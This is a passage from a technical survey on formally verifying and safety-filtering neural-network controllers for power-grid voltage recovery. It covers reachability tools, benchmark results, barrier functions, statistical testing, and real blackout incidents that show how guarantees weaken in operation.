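The usual method is forward reachability. A tool computes an enclosure, which is a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can be in at a given time. Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, so tools use somewhat larger sets with simple shapes, such as boxes. Each control step has four parts:

1. Take the enclosure of the possible states at this moment.
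2. Bound the actions that the network can choose anywhere in that enclosure.
3. Advance the physics under all those actions until the network's next update, and enclose the states in between as well.
4. Compare the result with the bound that applies at that time, then repeat from the new enclosure.

Suppose the voltage just after a fault clears is between 0.85 and 0.87 p.u. The controller updates every 0.1 seconds and raises the voltage V at a rate of 1 − V per second. In the first step the rate is between 0.13 and 0.15 p.u. per second, so the voltage at 0.1 seconds is between 0.85 + 0.013 = 0.863 and 0.87 + 0.015 = 0.885 p.u.

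A moving bound adds little work, because each enclosure already belongs to a known time and the tool only has to look up the floor for that time. If the bound jumps partway through a step, as it does at 0.33 seconds in the step from 0.3 to 0.4, the tool must either end a step at the jump or apply the stricter floor to the whole step.

With a fixed bound, the tool can stop as soon as a new enclosure lies inside the previous one, because the loop can then never reach any new states. With a moving bound, the tool can stop this way only after the bound has stopped changing, which for the voltage criterion's floor is after 1.5 seconds.

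### Why late deadlines are harder to prove

The enclosure in the example is larger than it needs to be. Its lower end combines the lowest voltage with the lowest rate of rise, but this controller raises low voltages fastest, so that combination never occurs. The true range at 0.1 seconds is 0.865 to 0.883 p.u. The true range gets 10% narrower with each step, while the enclosure gets 10% wider:

| Time since clearance | Floor (p.u.) | True lowest voltage | Lowest voltage in the enclosure |
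|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.90 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| 1.0 s | 0.90 | 0.948 | 0.925 |
| 1.5 s | 0.95 | 0.969 | 0.929 |

The controller meets both the half-second and 1.5-second deadlines, but the tool can prove only the first. If the enclosure crosses the floor, the tool returns "unknown" unless it finds an actual path that breaks the bound, because the crossing alone doesn't show that the controller fails.

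One remedy is to split the starting range and treat each part separately. With four equal parts, the lowest voltage at 1.5 seconds rises to 0.959 p.u., which is enough. But the number of parts multiplies with every state variable, so four parts in each of 20 variables make about a trillion combinations.

Another remedy is to track how later states depend on the starting state. A Taylor model does this with a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that covers the remaining error. In the example, the polynomial for the voltage at 1.5 seconds is 0.794 + 0.206V(0), and the enclosure has no excess width. Real networks and physics aren't linear, so the error interval isn't zero. Shen and Chou (2026) note in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that the error can build up as steps repeat over long horizons.

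A run-time filter makes the loop's reachable states harder to enclose, because it solves an optimisation problem at every step. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, controllers that plan by gradient descent. They treat each descent step as a step of the system. For a simplified quadcopter, the planned actions add eight variables to the six physical ones, and five seconds of flight include 250 descent steps. For a pole balanced on a cart, the formula for one component of the gradient has over 31,000 terms. They still verified that both systems reach a box around the target from a range of starting states.

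### The 2026 competition on closed loops

The best overview of what tools can prove comes from a yearly comparison. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on twelve benchmark problems. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the physical systems have at most 12 state variables. Half of the problems require the system to reach a set of states by a deadline:

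| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 s | Verified by three tools, violated in a fourth tool's version of the loop |
| Cart with a rotating weight | Reach a target region within 5 s | Verified by all four tools for two controllers |
| Car-like robot | Reach a target region within 10 s | Verified by three tools |
| Robot with an obstacle | Avoid the obstacle for 6 s and be at the goal at 6 s | One controller verified by all four tools, the other by two |
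| Quadrotor | Settle at an altitude of 0.94 to 1.06 within 5 s | Verified by two tools |
| Pole on a cart | Position, angle and angular speed within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 s | Not verified for the full starting set |

The pendulum is the closest to voltage recovery because it starts outside its bound. The angle is between 1.0 and 1.175 radians at first, and it has half a second to get below 1. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved that it does, taking 0.6 to 4.1 seconds. immrax found a violation because it treats the network as acting continuously, whereas the benchmark's network updates every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be correct because they concern different loops, so a proof is valid only for the update timing it assumes.

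A requirement that begins late can be hard to verify. For the pole on a cart, it begins after 8 seconds, and the network updates every 0.02 seconds, so it acts 400 times before then. CORA succeeded only after the ranges of the four starting variables were each shrunk to 40% of their size, which leaves 2.6% of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent updates make the enclosures looser.

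CORA took 33 seconds on the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach, which split the starting set into 1,024 parts, took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

Two other problems have limits that change with the state. In one, a car must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at its own speed behind a braking car. All four tools verified this for five seconds of driving, and the slowest took 3.2 seconds to compute the result. In the other, a spacecraft approaching a docking point must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. No tool proved that the spacecraft would obey the limit for the required 40 seconds from every state in the full starting set. The simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grew uncontrollably.

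The tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025 on the same twelve problems, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. None of the benchmarks models a power grid, and none of their networks has memory, whereas one of Vu and colleagues' load-shedding controllers does. To verify that controller, a tool would have to track its memory as additional state variables.

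### Training a controller that tools can verify

The robot with an obstacle has two controllers of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. How a network was trained can therefore affect verification time as much as its size does.

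In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a controller until a tool can prove it safe for a few steps, then extend the horizon in stages. Training for later steps can invalidate the proof for earlier ones, so they keep a list of starting states from which the controller violated a bound, or nearly did, at any stage. If one network can't cover all the starting states, they train another for the rest.

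On five driving and drone tasks, the proofs covered up to ten times as many steps as proofs for controllers from earlier methods. The proofs depend on a neural network model of the physics. Beyond the verified horizon, the only evidence of safety is from simulation. Shen and Chou later added the size of the enclosure to the training objective to favour controllers whose enclosures stay small. Their experiments include systems with up to 72 variables.

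### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining after a failed proof changes the whole network and can introduce new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which instead changes only the actions that must change for the proof to succeed. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each.

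When an enclosure enters the unsafe region, ReachECO searches for a different action at the step just before. If no action helps, it goes back another step and searches for a sequence that stays safe for one step longer. In the voltage model, for example, a controller that holds the voltage at 0.82 p.u. has to start raising it by the 0.1-second mark to meet the half-second deadline. A solver then picks one action for each cell so that the repairs work together, favoring actions close to the original ones.

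Kresse and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Car following.** ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they never hit the car in front, however long they run. This took 19 seconds on average when the method knew only what counts as a collision. It took 2 seconds when it also knew every state from which a collision is unavoidable. Average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Fine-tuning with a competing method made none of the controllers fully safe, even in simulation.
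- **Spacecraft docking.** This is a variant of the competition's unsolved problem, with new controllers and a larger starting region. ReachECO certified three controllers all the way to docking, over more than 850 steps, in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes, one needed changes in five cells, and one in 3,309 cells, which is less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.
- **A car with two obstacles.** The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the enclosure reached an obstacle at the third step. Changing 39 cells fixed this in 42 seconds. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or the enclosure may simply have been too large.

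The unsafe regions in these tasks are fixed, and each cell's action never changes. With a recovery deadline, the right action also depends on the time left, so the cells would have to be defined by the timer as well as the existing inputs, which would multiply their number.

### Proving temporal-logic formulas

Enclosures can also bound the robustness score of an STL formula. In the earlier example, the margin above the floor is between 0.001 and 0.033 p.u. at half a second, and between −0.021 and 0.063 at 1.5 seconds. The score for the whole criterion is the lowest margin, so it lies between −0.021 and 0.033. Every recovery would meet the criterion if the lower bound were positive and fail it if the upper bound were negative, but neither is true here, so the result is inconclusive.

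Requirements with "eventually" are harder to prove this way. Every path may reach the target within the window, but at different times, so no single enclosure is entirely inside the target. The voltage criterion avoids this problem because it uses only "always".

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses such limits to find faults in control software. A program that can take any of k branches at each step has k^H possible sequences over H steps, so the method groups sequences and bounds the score of each group. It discards the groups that are certain to be safe and searches the others for an actual violation. On a water tank and a car engine, this cut the time to find violations by up to 98%. Both controllers were conventional programs. The physics model was a neural network, and the method assumes a known limit on that model's error.

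### Learned certificates

A certificate avoids following the system step by step. It is a function b(x,t), like the barrier functions that filters use, with three properties:

- b is zero or positive at every permitted starting state.
- Wherever b is zero or positive, the state meets the bound for that time.
- Under the actual controller, db/dt ≥ −α(b) wherever b is zero or positive.

If all three conditions hold, the loop never breaks the bound. A filter requires only that some permitted action satisfy the third, whereas a certificate requires that the learned controller's own action satisfy it.

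This makes a difference for the voltage ramp 0.80 + 0.2t. The example controller raises the voltage at 1 − V, which is only 0.1 p.u. per second when V is 0.90. A voltage on the ramp would therefore fall below it, and b = V − (0.80 + 0.2t) fails the third condition. A curve that fits this controller is

ℓ(t) = 1 − 0.15e^(−t).

The bound ℓ(t) starts at 0.85 p.u. and stays above every step of the staircase, reaching 0.909 p.u. at 0.5 seconds and 0.967 p.u. at 1.5 seconds. If the controller acts continuously, b = V − ℓ(t) satisfies db/dt = −b, so all three conditions hold and no enclosure error builds up.

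For a complicated system, nobody can write such a function by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. A tool then has to check the conditions over the whole region of interest, not just at the training points. If it finds a state that violates a condition, researchers add that state to the training data and repeat the process. Proven examples are still small. In the 2026 network competition, the benchmark on certificates for control systems has networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Testing a learned certificate only on samples provides evidence of safety but does not prove it.

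### A filter and a proof on grid models

The most relevant test for power systems combines a barrier filter with forward reachability. In *Power System CBFs* (control barrier functions), Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) point out that earlier barrier methods for grids usually eliminate the network equations, which removes the bus voltages from the model. Their model keeps those equations. Generator speeds and controller states change gradually, while the bus voltages at each instant follow from the requirement that power balance at every bus. They note that earlier reachability studies verified stability after a disturbance and bus voltage limits on a 30-bus grid, but without a safety filter in the loop.

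The filter adjusts the set points of the generators' voltage and speed controllers. A change in a set point passes through several intermediate states before it affects the voltage, so the barriers for voltage have a relative degree of four or five. If the set points can't move far enough to satisfy the barrier conditions, the filter permits a violation at a heavy penalty. The controllers behind the filter were conventional, although the framework also accepts learned ones.

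The researchers first simulated difficult cases on two standard test grids, one with four generators and the other the 39-bus grid. Their measure for voltage is

h = (V − 0.95)(1.05 − V),

which is negative outside the band from 0.95 to 1.05 p.u.

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Four generators, load rises 5% | Voltage left its band | Voltage and frequency stayed in their bands |
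| Four generators, one disconnects | Frequency left its band | Frequency left its band by slightly less |
| 39 buses, one generator disconnects | Frequency stayed in its band | The filter had nothing to do |
| 39 buses, load rises 15% in 1 s | Lowest h: −0.023 | Lowest h: −0.004 |
| 39 buses, load rises 20% in 2 s | Voltage collapsed at 2.61 s | No collapse, lowest h: −0.006 |

In the 15% case, the filter shrank the violation in h by a factor of 5.6. Because rising load pulls voltage down, the two values of h correspond to lowest voltages of about 0.84 p.u. without the filter and 0.92 p.u. with it. The filter helped in both of the larger load increases, but the voltage still left its band, so safety cannot be proved for these cases.

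The proofs cover much milder events. For the four-generator grid, Albustami and colleagues certified that all generator voltages stay in the band for 1.5 seconds while load rises by 2%, with at least 0.013 p.u. to spare. For the 39-bus grid, they certified frequency instead of voltage, proving that all ten generators stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal for 2.5 seconds during a 2% load rise, with 0.4 Hz to spare. That proof took about eight minutes.

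Both proofs assume that the load stays close to a forecast, within about 1% of the planned ramp. The researchers originally limited only how sharply the load and its rates of change could vary, but those limits allowed absurd cases, including a load that grows to thousands of times its normal size within 1.5 seconds.

The proofs also show little about the filter. The reachability tool assumes either that the filter stays inactive throughout or that its output can be anything within the permitted limits. In the first case, the proof shows that the existing controllers are safe on their own. In the second, it would hold for any filter with the same output limits, including a faulty one. That makes the proof robust, and it could also cover a learned controller with those limits. But it can't show that the filter makes an otherwise unsafe situation safe for the grid, which is the main reason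 to have one.

Grid size is another obstacle, because the method has to build symbolic formulas for the whole grid before computing anything. Building them took seconds for the four-generator grid and minutes for the 39-bus grid. In preliminary tests on a 140-bus grid, it did not finish in practical time.

The theorem does not cover recovery windows, because its bands are fixed and the system must start inside them. Two generator buses in the 39-bus grid start below 0.95 p.u., so the researchers left them out. After a short circuit, many buses would start below the band. The theory also applies only between sudden events, such as a breaker opening or a controller reaching a hard limit. A proof of recovery would have to cover every state a fault could produce, use the staircase in place of the band, and include stalling motors.

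### When proof is out of reach

Engineers who can't prove a requirement can still look for violations. Falsification is an automated search for a starting state or disturbance that makes the robustness score negative. One violation shows that the requirement fails, at least in the model. In the closed-loop competition, three tools disproved an aircraft controller's requirement in 2 to 7 seconds, and JuliaReach did so by starting every variable at its highest value. But engineers can't estimate a failure rate from a search that finds no violations, because the cases it tests aren't a random sample.

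Random sampling does give one. Suppose engineers draw N scenarios independently from the range of expected conditions and the controller passes them all. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For the car with two obstacles, N was 1,000, so the limit is 0.3%. The original controller could have failed in one run out of 400 and still have passed the test. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Vu and colleagues tested two faults, so the limit would be 78% even if those faults had been chosen at random.

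The formula applies only to scenarios that engineers did not use to adjust the controller. Scenario optimisation gives similar limits for some designs tuned on the scenarios themselves, but it needs more scenarios as the number of adjustable parameters grows.

Conformal prediction puts an error margin on a forecast without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model predicts the lowest margin above the voltage floor during a recovery. Engineers run 99 new faults, record how far the actual margin falls short of the prediction each time, and take the 95th smallest shortfall, say 0.012 p.u. For the next fault, there is at least a 95% chance that the actual margin will be no more than 0.012 p.u. below the prediction.

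The 95% figure holds only if the next fault comes from the same population as the first 99, and it is an average over all faults. The prediction could be right for every mild fault and wrong for the worst 5%, which are the faults emergency control is meant to handle.

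## Why do guarantees weaken in real operation?

The filters and proofs described so far assume that commands take effect at once, the recovery clock is right, the controller knows the state, and nothing else on the grid acts on its own. None of these assumptions holds on a real grid. Engineers can often compensate by adding a margin, which makes the controller act earlier and shed more load. But a margin doesn't help once the actuators are at full effort, or when a power plant disconnects for a reason the model leaves out.

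### Commands that act late

In the earlier example where voltage can rise by at most 0.2 p.u. per second, a 0.1-second delay raised the lowest workable voltage at clearance by 0.02 p.u., to 0.82 p.u. This increase is proportional to the delay. The load-shedding scheme of Tapia Suárez and colleagues can disconnect load as late as 0.3 seconds after clearance. If the voltage stays flat until then, it must be at least 0.86 p.u. at clearance.

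A barrier filter that ignores the delay can miss the deadline even when the voltage starts high enough. Suppose the filter uses the ramp 0.80 + 0.2t and k = 5, the voltage is 0.82 p.u., and the network's output is to wait. At clearance the margin is 0.02 p.u., so the filter commands a rise of only 0.1 p.u. per second. By the time that command takes effect 0.1 seconds later, the ramp has reached the voltage, which must now rise at the full 0.2 p.u. per second to keep up. The voltage falls 0.005 p.u. below the ramp and is only 0.895 p.u. at the deadline, when 0.90 p.u. is required.

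*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explains the general problem, which is that during the delay the system runs on commands the controller has already sent and can't take back. The filter should therefore predict the state at the moment a new command will take effect and apply the barrier condition to that state rather than the present one. In the example, the predicted margin is zero, so the filter commands full effort immediately and the voltage reaches exactly 0.90.

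The prediction can be wrong too. If stalling motors pull the voltage down by 0.05 p.u. per second during the delay, the predicted voltage is 0.005 p.u. too high, and the filter needs at least that much extra margin.

### Between two updates

A digital controller holds each action until its next update. The usual discrete-time safety condition, used for example in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), lets the barrier function h shrink by at most a fixed fraction per update. This keeps h nonnegative at every update but not necessarily between updates.

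*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a margin δ to cover the gap:

h(next update) − h(now) ≥ −γ(h(now)) + δ, with δ ≥ L·M·T.

Here γ sets how much of the current margin the system may use up in one step, T is the time between updates, M is the state's maximum speed, and L is how strongly h responds to changes in the state. The product LMT is the most h can change in one period.

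The margin must also account for how fast the floor moves. If the voltage could fall by up to 0.2 p.u. per second while the floor rises by 0.2 p.u. per second, h could shrink by 0.4 p.u. per second. The required margin is then 0.008 p.u. with updates every 0.02 seconds and 0.04 p.u. with updates every 0.1 seconds. The larger margin raises the lowest starting voltage from 0.80 to 0.84 p.u.

This is more than the example needs, because the formula allows for the voltage falling at full speed even while the filter is raising it. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) uses the term "controller margin" for the extra amount that a sampled condition requires over the continuous one, and looks for conditions that keep this margin small, since a larger one requires stronger control action.

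A designer can also tolerate small violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding each action is small enough, the system stays inside a slightly enlarged set. To use this result for a deadline, the designer has to know how much larger that set is. For instance, if the voltage never falls more than 0.005 p.u. below the filter's floor, a floor of 0.905 keeps the voltage at or above the real limit of 0.90.

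Delay and sampling usually occur together. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) counts a state as safe only if a backup controller that updates at the same intervals as the main one can keep the system safe from there. This backup may need to start earlier than one that updates continuously, so the set of safe states can be smaller.

### A recovery clock that starts late

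A timer that starts 0.1 seconds late can leave the voltage at 0.88 p.u. when the bound requires 0.90. If the designer knows that detection is never more than 0.1 seconds late, they can start the timer at 0.1 seconds instead of zero. When detection is prompt, the controller then finishes its recovery 0.1 seconds early and sheds load sooner than necessary.

A missed detection is worse, because the timer never starts. One fallback is a second timer that starts when the voltage first drops below 0.90 p.u. and needs no signal from the breakers. Because it starts with the fault, it is 0.15 seconds ahead after a 0.15-second fault, and the filter requires 0.83 p.u. at clearance instead of 0.80. If the voltage at clearance is between those levels, full effort would still meet the deadline, but the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, so the designer has to specify full effort as the response.

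### Faults that repeat

Repeated faults can cause trouble even when each recovery is complete before the next fault, so that resetting the timer is not an issue.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves eastern North America. Automatic equipment kept reconnecting the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds, according to Power Magazine. The breakers cleared each fault correctly within 42 to 66 milliseconds, but voltage in the area dipped to between 0.25 and 0.40 p.u., and the grid lost about 1.5 GW of demand, all of it from data centres. The regulator NERC warned grid operators in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that such losses can happen even when faults clear normally.

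Some data centres count voltage disturbances to decide when to switch to their backup supply. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* describes a typical scheme in which three disturbances within a minute trigger the switch, and someone must then reconnect the data centre by hand. The six faults were about 16 seconds apart on average, so a 1.5-second voltage recovery would normally have finished before the next fault. A timer that resets when each fault clears would therefore have worked as intended, but the counters would not have reset, so the third fault could disconnect load that had stayed connected through the first two.

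Wind turbines did something similar in South Australia on 28 September 2016, when tornadoes damaged three transmission lines. According to the Parliament of South Australia (2017), the faults caused six voltage dips in two minutes, and all the wind farms kept running through them until eight farms reached a preset limit on the number of dips allowed in two minutes. Those eight then cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes the Australian Energy Market Operator as saying that it didn't know about this setting because none of the turbine models it had received included it.

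A controller trained and verified on those models would have missed the same behavior. Adding each plant's counter to the state would fix this, and is easy if the plants' owners disclose it. If they don't, the designer has to assume that the plants could disconnect after any fault.

### Measurements with errors

A safety margin can cover a measurement error of known size. If a voltmeter is accurate to within 0.005 p.u., the controller can enforce a lower limit of 0.905 p.u. instead of 0.90. The error is harder to bound when the measurement comes from another neural network, such as one that estimates a vehicle's position from camera images.

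*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies controllers that rely on estimates of the system's state. The standard Hamilton-Jacobi calculation lets the controller respond to the true state. The paper's method instead fixes the controller in advance and assumes that the measurement error takes the most harmful value within its bounds at every moment. It then finds every starting state from which no sequence of such errors can cause a failure.

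In their first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from a camera on the wing. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, then widened the assumed error bounds in steps. For an aircraft starting on the centreline, the proof held with bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the worst errors could drive it off the runway, but controllers with different settings still passed.

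This percentage is not the probability of a safe run. If the errors in successive images were independent, all the errors in a run of 100 images would be within the bounds only 73% of the time. The aircraft might well be safe in the other runs, but the proof doesn't cover them.

In the second test, a rover drives in the dark at 1 m/s and estimates its position from camera images. The error in each coordinate can grow by 0.1 metres for every second since the rover last switched on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. For each state, Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can drive without lights before a collision might become unavoidable, and they used the result to decide when to switch them on. Random testing was a poor substitute for this computation, because 10,000 simulated runs from each state still missed many of the unsafe states.

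The same reasoning applies when a communication link fails and a bus voltage reading stops updating. Suppose the floor is 0.90 p.u., the last reading was 0.93 p.u. and the voltage can fall by at most 0.1 p.u. per second. The controller can rely on the reading for 0.3 seconds. After that, it must assume the voltage is below the floor.

Both of these test systems have only three state variables, and an exact calculation for a whole grid would be far too large. Another approach is to tighten the barrier condition until it holds for every state consistent with the measurement. Lin and colleagues point out that such a barrier may not exist if the error bound is too large. The uncertainty is that large when two grids have the same voltages but different numbers of stalled motors, because an action that is sufficient in one is far too weak in the other.

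### Margins for an inaccurate model

Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, the kind usually used for load shedding, as "none intrinsic". The method also doesn't model its own estimation errors, so any allowance for an inaccurate model has to come from the filter or the proof.

That allowance can be a worst-case bound on the error or a probability distribution for it. A distribution usually permits a smaller margin because it doesn't treat extreme cases as certain. But it can also assign high probability to wrong values. Schoellig and colleagues note that this can happen with Bayesian linear regression, a common method, when the functions it combines don't suit the system. For example, a model fitted to recoveries in which no motors stalled could give a narrow range of predictions for a fault that stalls thousands.

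Worst-case bounds have the opposite problem, because each one adds to the others. In the voltage example, with the voltage flat until the controller acts, they accumulate like this:

| Allowance added | Lowest workable voltage at clearance (p.u.) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| Commands act 0.1 s late | 0.820 |
| Detection of the clearance takes another 0.1 s | 0.840 |
| Voltmeter error of up to 0.005 p.u. | 0.845 |
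| Voltage rises at 0.15 p.u. per second instead of 0.2 | 0.860 |

A controller designed for the last row treats 0.83 p.u. as an emergency that it may already be unable to fix. On most days detection is prompt, the voltmeter is accurate and the motors are turning, so the controller disconnects customers unnecessarily. Engineers can reduce these disconnections by leaving out very unlikely combinations of errors, but then the guarantee becomes probabilistic and depends on how well they know the chance of several things going wrong together. A severe fault raises that chance, since the same deep voltage dip can stall motors, disturb measurements and disconnect plants.

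### When the actuators are at their limit

Fixed-time controllers are designed to guarantee recovery within a set time, however large the initial violation. *Fixed-Time Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks with Impedance Awareness* (Roy Chowdhury and Sarangan, 2026) presents one for local grids and analyzes what happens to this guarantee when the equipment runs out of power.

Their controller adjusts reactive power to bring voltages back to within 5% of nominal. It doesn't need exact line resistance and reactance, because it compensates for the uncertainty with a higher gain, meaning a stronger response to the same voltage error. In a test with exact line data, they used a gain of 10. When they doubled the resistance and reactance, their formula required at least 18.3, and they used 20.

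This robustness has a cost, because a controller with twice the gain demands about twice the rate of correction for the same error and reaches its limits sooner. Once a large disturbance saturates the actuators, the fixed-time guarantee no longer holds. Roy Chowdhury and Sarangan proved that the system can still return to the region where the guarantee applies, and that this takes at most

(size of the initial voltage error − e_max) / (r − d_max).

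Here e_max is the largest error the controller can handle without saturating, r is the minimum rate at which full effort is guaranteed to reduce the error, and d_max is the strongest opposing disturbance.

Suppose the voltage is 0.25 p.u. below nominal and the controller saturates above an error of 0.10 p.u. Full effort raises the voltage by 0.2 p.u. per second, while stalling motors pull it down by up to 0.05 p.u. per second. The extra time is then (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.2 − 0.05) = 1 second. If the voltage starts another 0.10 p.u. lower, the extra time grows to about 1.7 seconds. If the motors pull the voltage down faster than full effort can raise it, the formula puts no limit on the extra time. The fixed recovery time begins only after this extra time, so the half-second deadline passes before the guarantee applies.

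The bound also doesn't cover a disturbance that saturates the equipment while the line data are wrong, because the proof uses the exact line data to choose the saturated action.

In a simulation of a 33-bus network with two days of changing demand and solar output, the controller returned voltage to the permitted band in 6.4 to 7.3 seconds at the bus for which results were reported. Two other methods took 17.8 and 36.6 seconds. This is a clear improvement for daily voltage swings, but the tests included no short circuits, and even the fastest recovery took more than four times as long as the final deadline in the recovery criterion allows.

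### Equipment that acts on its own

Protection relays, limiters and other controllers also respond to a disturbance, and they may not behave as the designer assumed. The best documented recent case is the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

The voltage on the Spanish grid was too high on 28 April 2025. Many generators were absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage up and made further disconnections more likely. At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada tripped and cut off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later and 928 MW shortly after that, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The Spanish grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first trip.

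Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) argues that the Granada trip broke the rules, because the grid voltage there was below 418 kV and Spanish regulations require generators to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour. Red Eléctrica runs Spain's transmission grid, so it had an interest in finding fault with the generators. But the ENTSO-E panel, whose chairs came from Austria and Hungary, also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel counted at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants had thresholds below the legal limits and some tripped with no time delay.

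The panel couldn't establish why most of the early trips happened. Red Eléctrica said the voltage was also within limits before the Badajoz trips, but Modern Power Systems reports that the panel recorded 435.4 kV at one of them, above the 435 kV limit for normal operation. The loss of generation may have affected that reading.

Red Eléctrica suggests that the voltage inside some plants was much higher than on the grid. Operators had set the plants' transformers to compensate for low voltage a few minutes earlier, and the transformers may have adjusted too slowly when the voltage rose. If so, a controller that measured only the grid side would not have detected the higher voltage inside the plants.

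Automatic load shedding started as designed once the frequency fell, but it couldn't stop the collapse. According to Red Eléctrica, it made the overvoltage worse, because disconnecting demand raises voltage. A controller trained to fix low voltage by shedding load would therefore worsen this kind of disturbance with the only action it has. The safe set needs a realistic upper limit on voltage as well as a lower one, and the filter needs another action to use when the voltage is near the upper limit.

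Large consumers can set off the same kind of chain reaction. PJM found that when data centres in its territory switched to backup power in July 2026, the sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 MW disconnected in response. This second wave made up more than a quarter of the total loss.

A designer can allow for early disconnections by keeping the voltage further from its limits. If losing a nearby plant would immediately lower the voltage by 0.03 p.u., the voltage has to stay 0.03 p.u. above the ramp throughout the recovery. The lowest workable value at clearance then rises from 0.80 to 0.83 p.u., or to 0.86 p.u. for two such plants. Checking the plants' settings requires no load shedding, and the ENTSO-E panel recommended both this and investigating every unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day. But rooftop solar systems also contributed to the blackout,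 and grid operators cannot monitor or control most of them.

Other controllers can weaken a guarantee even when they all work correctly. Suppose two substations can each raise the voltage by 0.1 p.u. per second, and both must act at full effort to meet a half-second deadline. If the first substation's filter relies on the second substation and a communication fault blocks the second, a voltage that starts at 0.80 p.u. reaches only 0.85 p.u. by the deadline. If both filters are designed to act alone, they can together shed about twice as much load as a mild dip requires.

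Generators also have limiters that reduce their voltage support after some seconds to prevent overheating. A grid can therefore meet the 1.5-second deadline but still fall below 0.95 p.u. later.

### A network that meets its filter for the first time

A network trained without a filter learns from situations that its own actions create. Once a filter changes those actions, the network can reach situations that never came up in training.

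Suppose a load-shedding network learned to shed load in one large block. If a filter makes it shed a little at a time, the grid enters combinations of low voltage and partly shed load that the network has never encountered, and the network may propose poor actions there. If the network also has memory but receives no information about the filter's changes, its memory will reflect the actions it proposed instead of those the grid received.

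The filter can still keep the system safe when the learned controller proposes bad actions, as long as the filter's model is right and the actuators are strong enough. But it has to intervene more often, and the system stays closer to the edge of the safe set as it recovers, where the errors described above matter most.

Training with the filter in place, as Liu and colleagues and Yüksel and colleagues did, exposes the network to these situations. The BarrierNet tests leave it unclear how much this helps. The filter without learning did worse, but it also had randomly chosen constants, so the network's experience with the filter may explain only part of the difference. But a network that always trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself, and it can then fail badly if the filter is switched off or has a wrong model.

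Another option is to leave the network alone and train the filter around it. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, did this for a robot hand that moves an object between its fingers without dropping it. They first trained a network for the task, froze it, and then trained a second network to correct its actions. A single setting determines how strong the corrections are. The tests on the real hand covered 4,800 target positions and 13.3 hours:

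| Source of the object's position | Drops without the filter | Drops with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-capture cameras around the hand | 16 | 4 |
| One camera on the wrist | 88 | 46 |

With motion capture, the hand reached 95.2% of its targets without the filter and 91.5% with it. If the researchers divided the targets evenly among the four set-ups, the filter prevented 12 drops, but the hand reached about 44 fewer targets. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a wineglass, which was one of the objects they used. In the same table, the filter prevented three quarters of the drops with motion capture but only about half with the wrist camera, so its effectiveness depends heavily on measurement.

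Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that learned filters like theirs give up formal guarantees. Their filter is also fitted to one frozen network, so engineers who retrain the network would have to test it with the filter again and perhaps retrain the filter.

Retraining a controller voids some formal guarantees but not others. A barrier filter's proof remains valid, and so does a property that the network's structure enforces. A reachability proof for the closed loop or a learned certificate covers only one set of weights, so even a small update voids it. A controller that keeps learning while it runs would need a new proof after every update, or a filter whose guarantee holds for any network.
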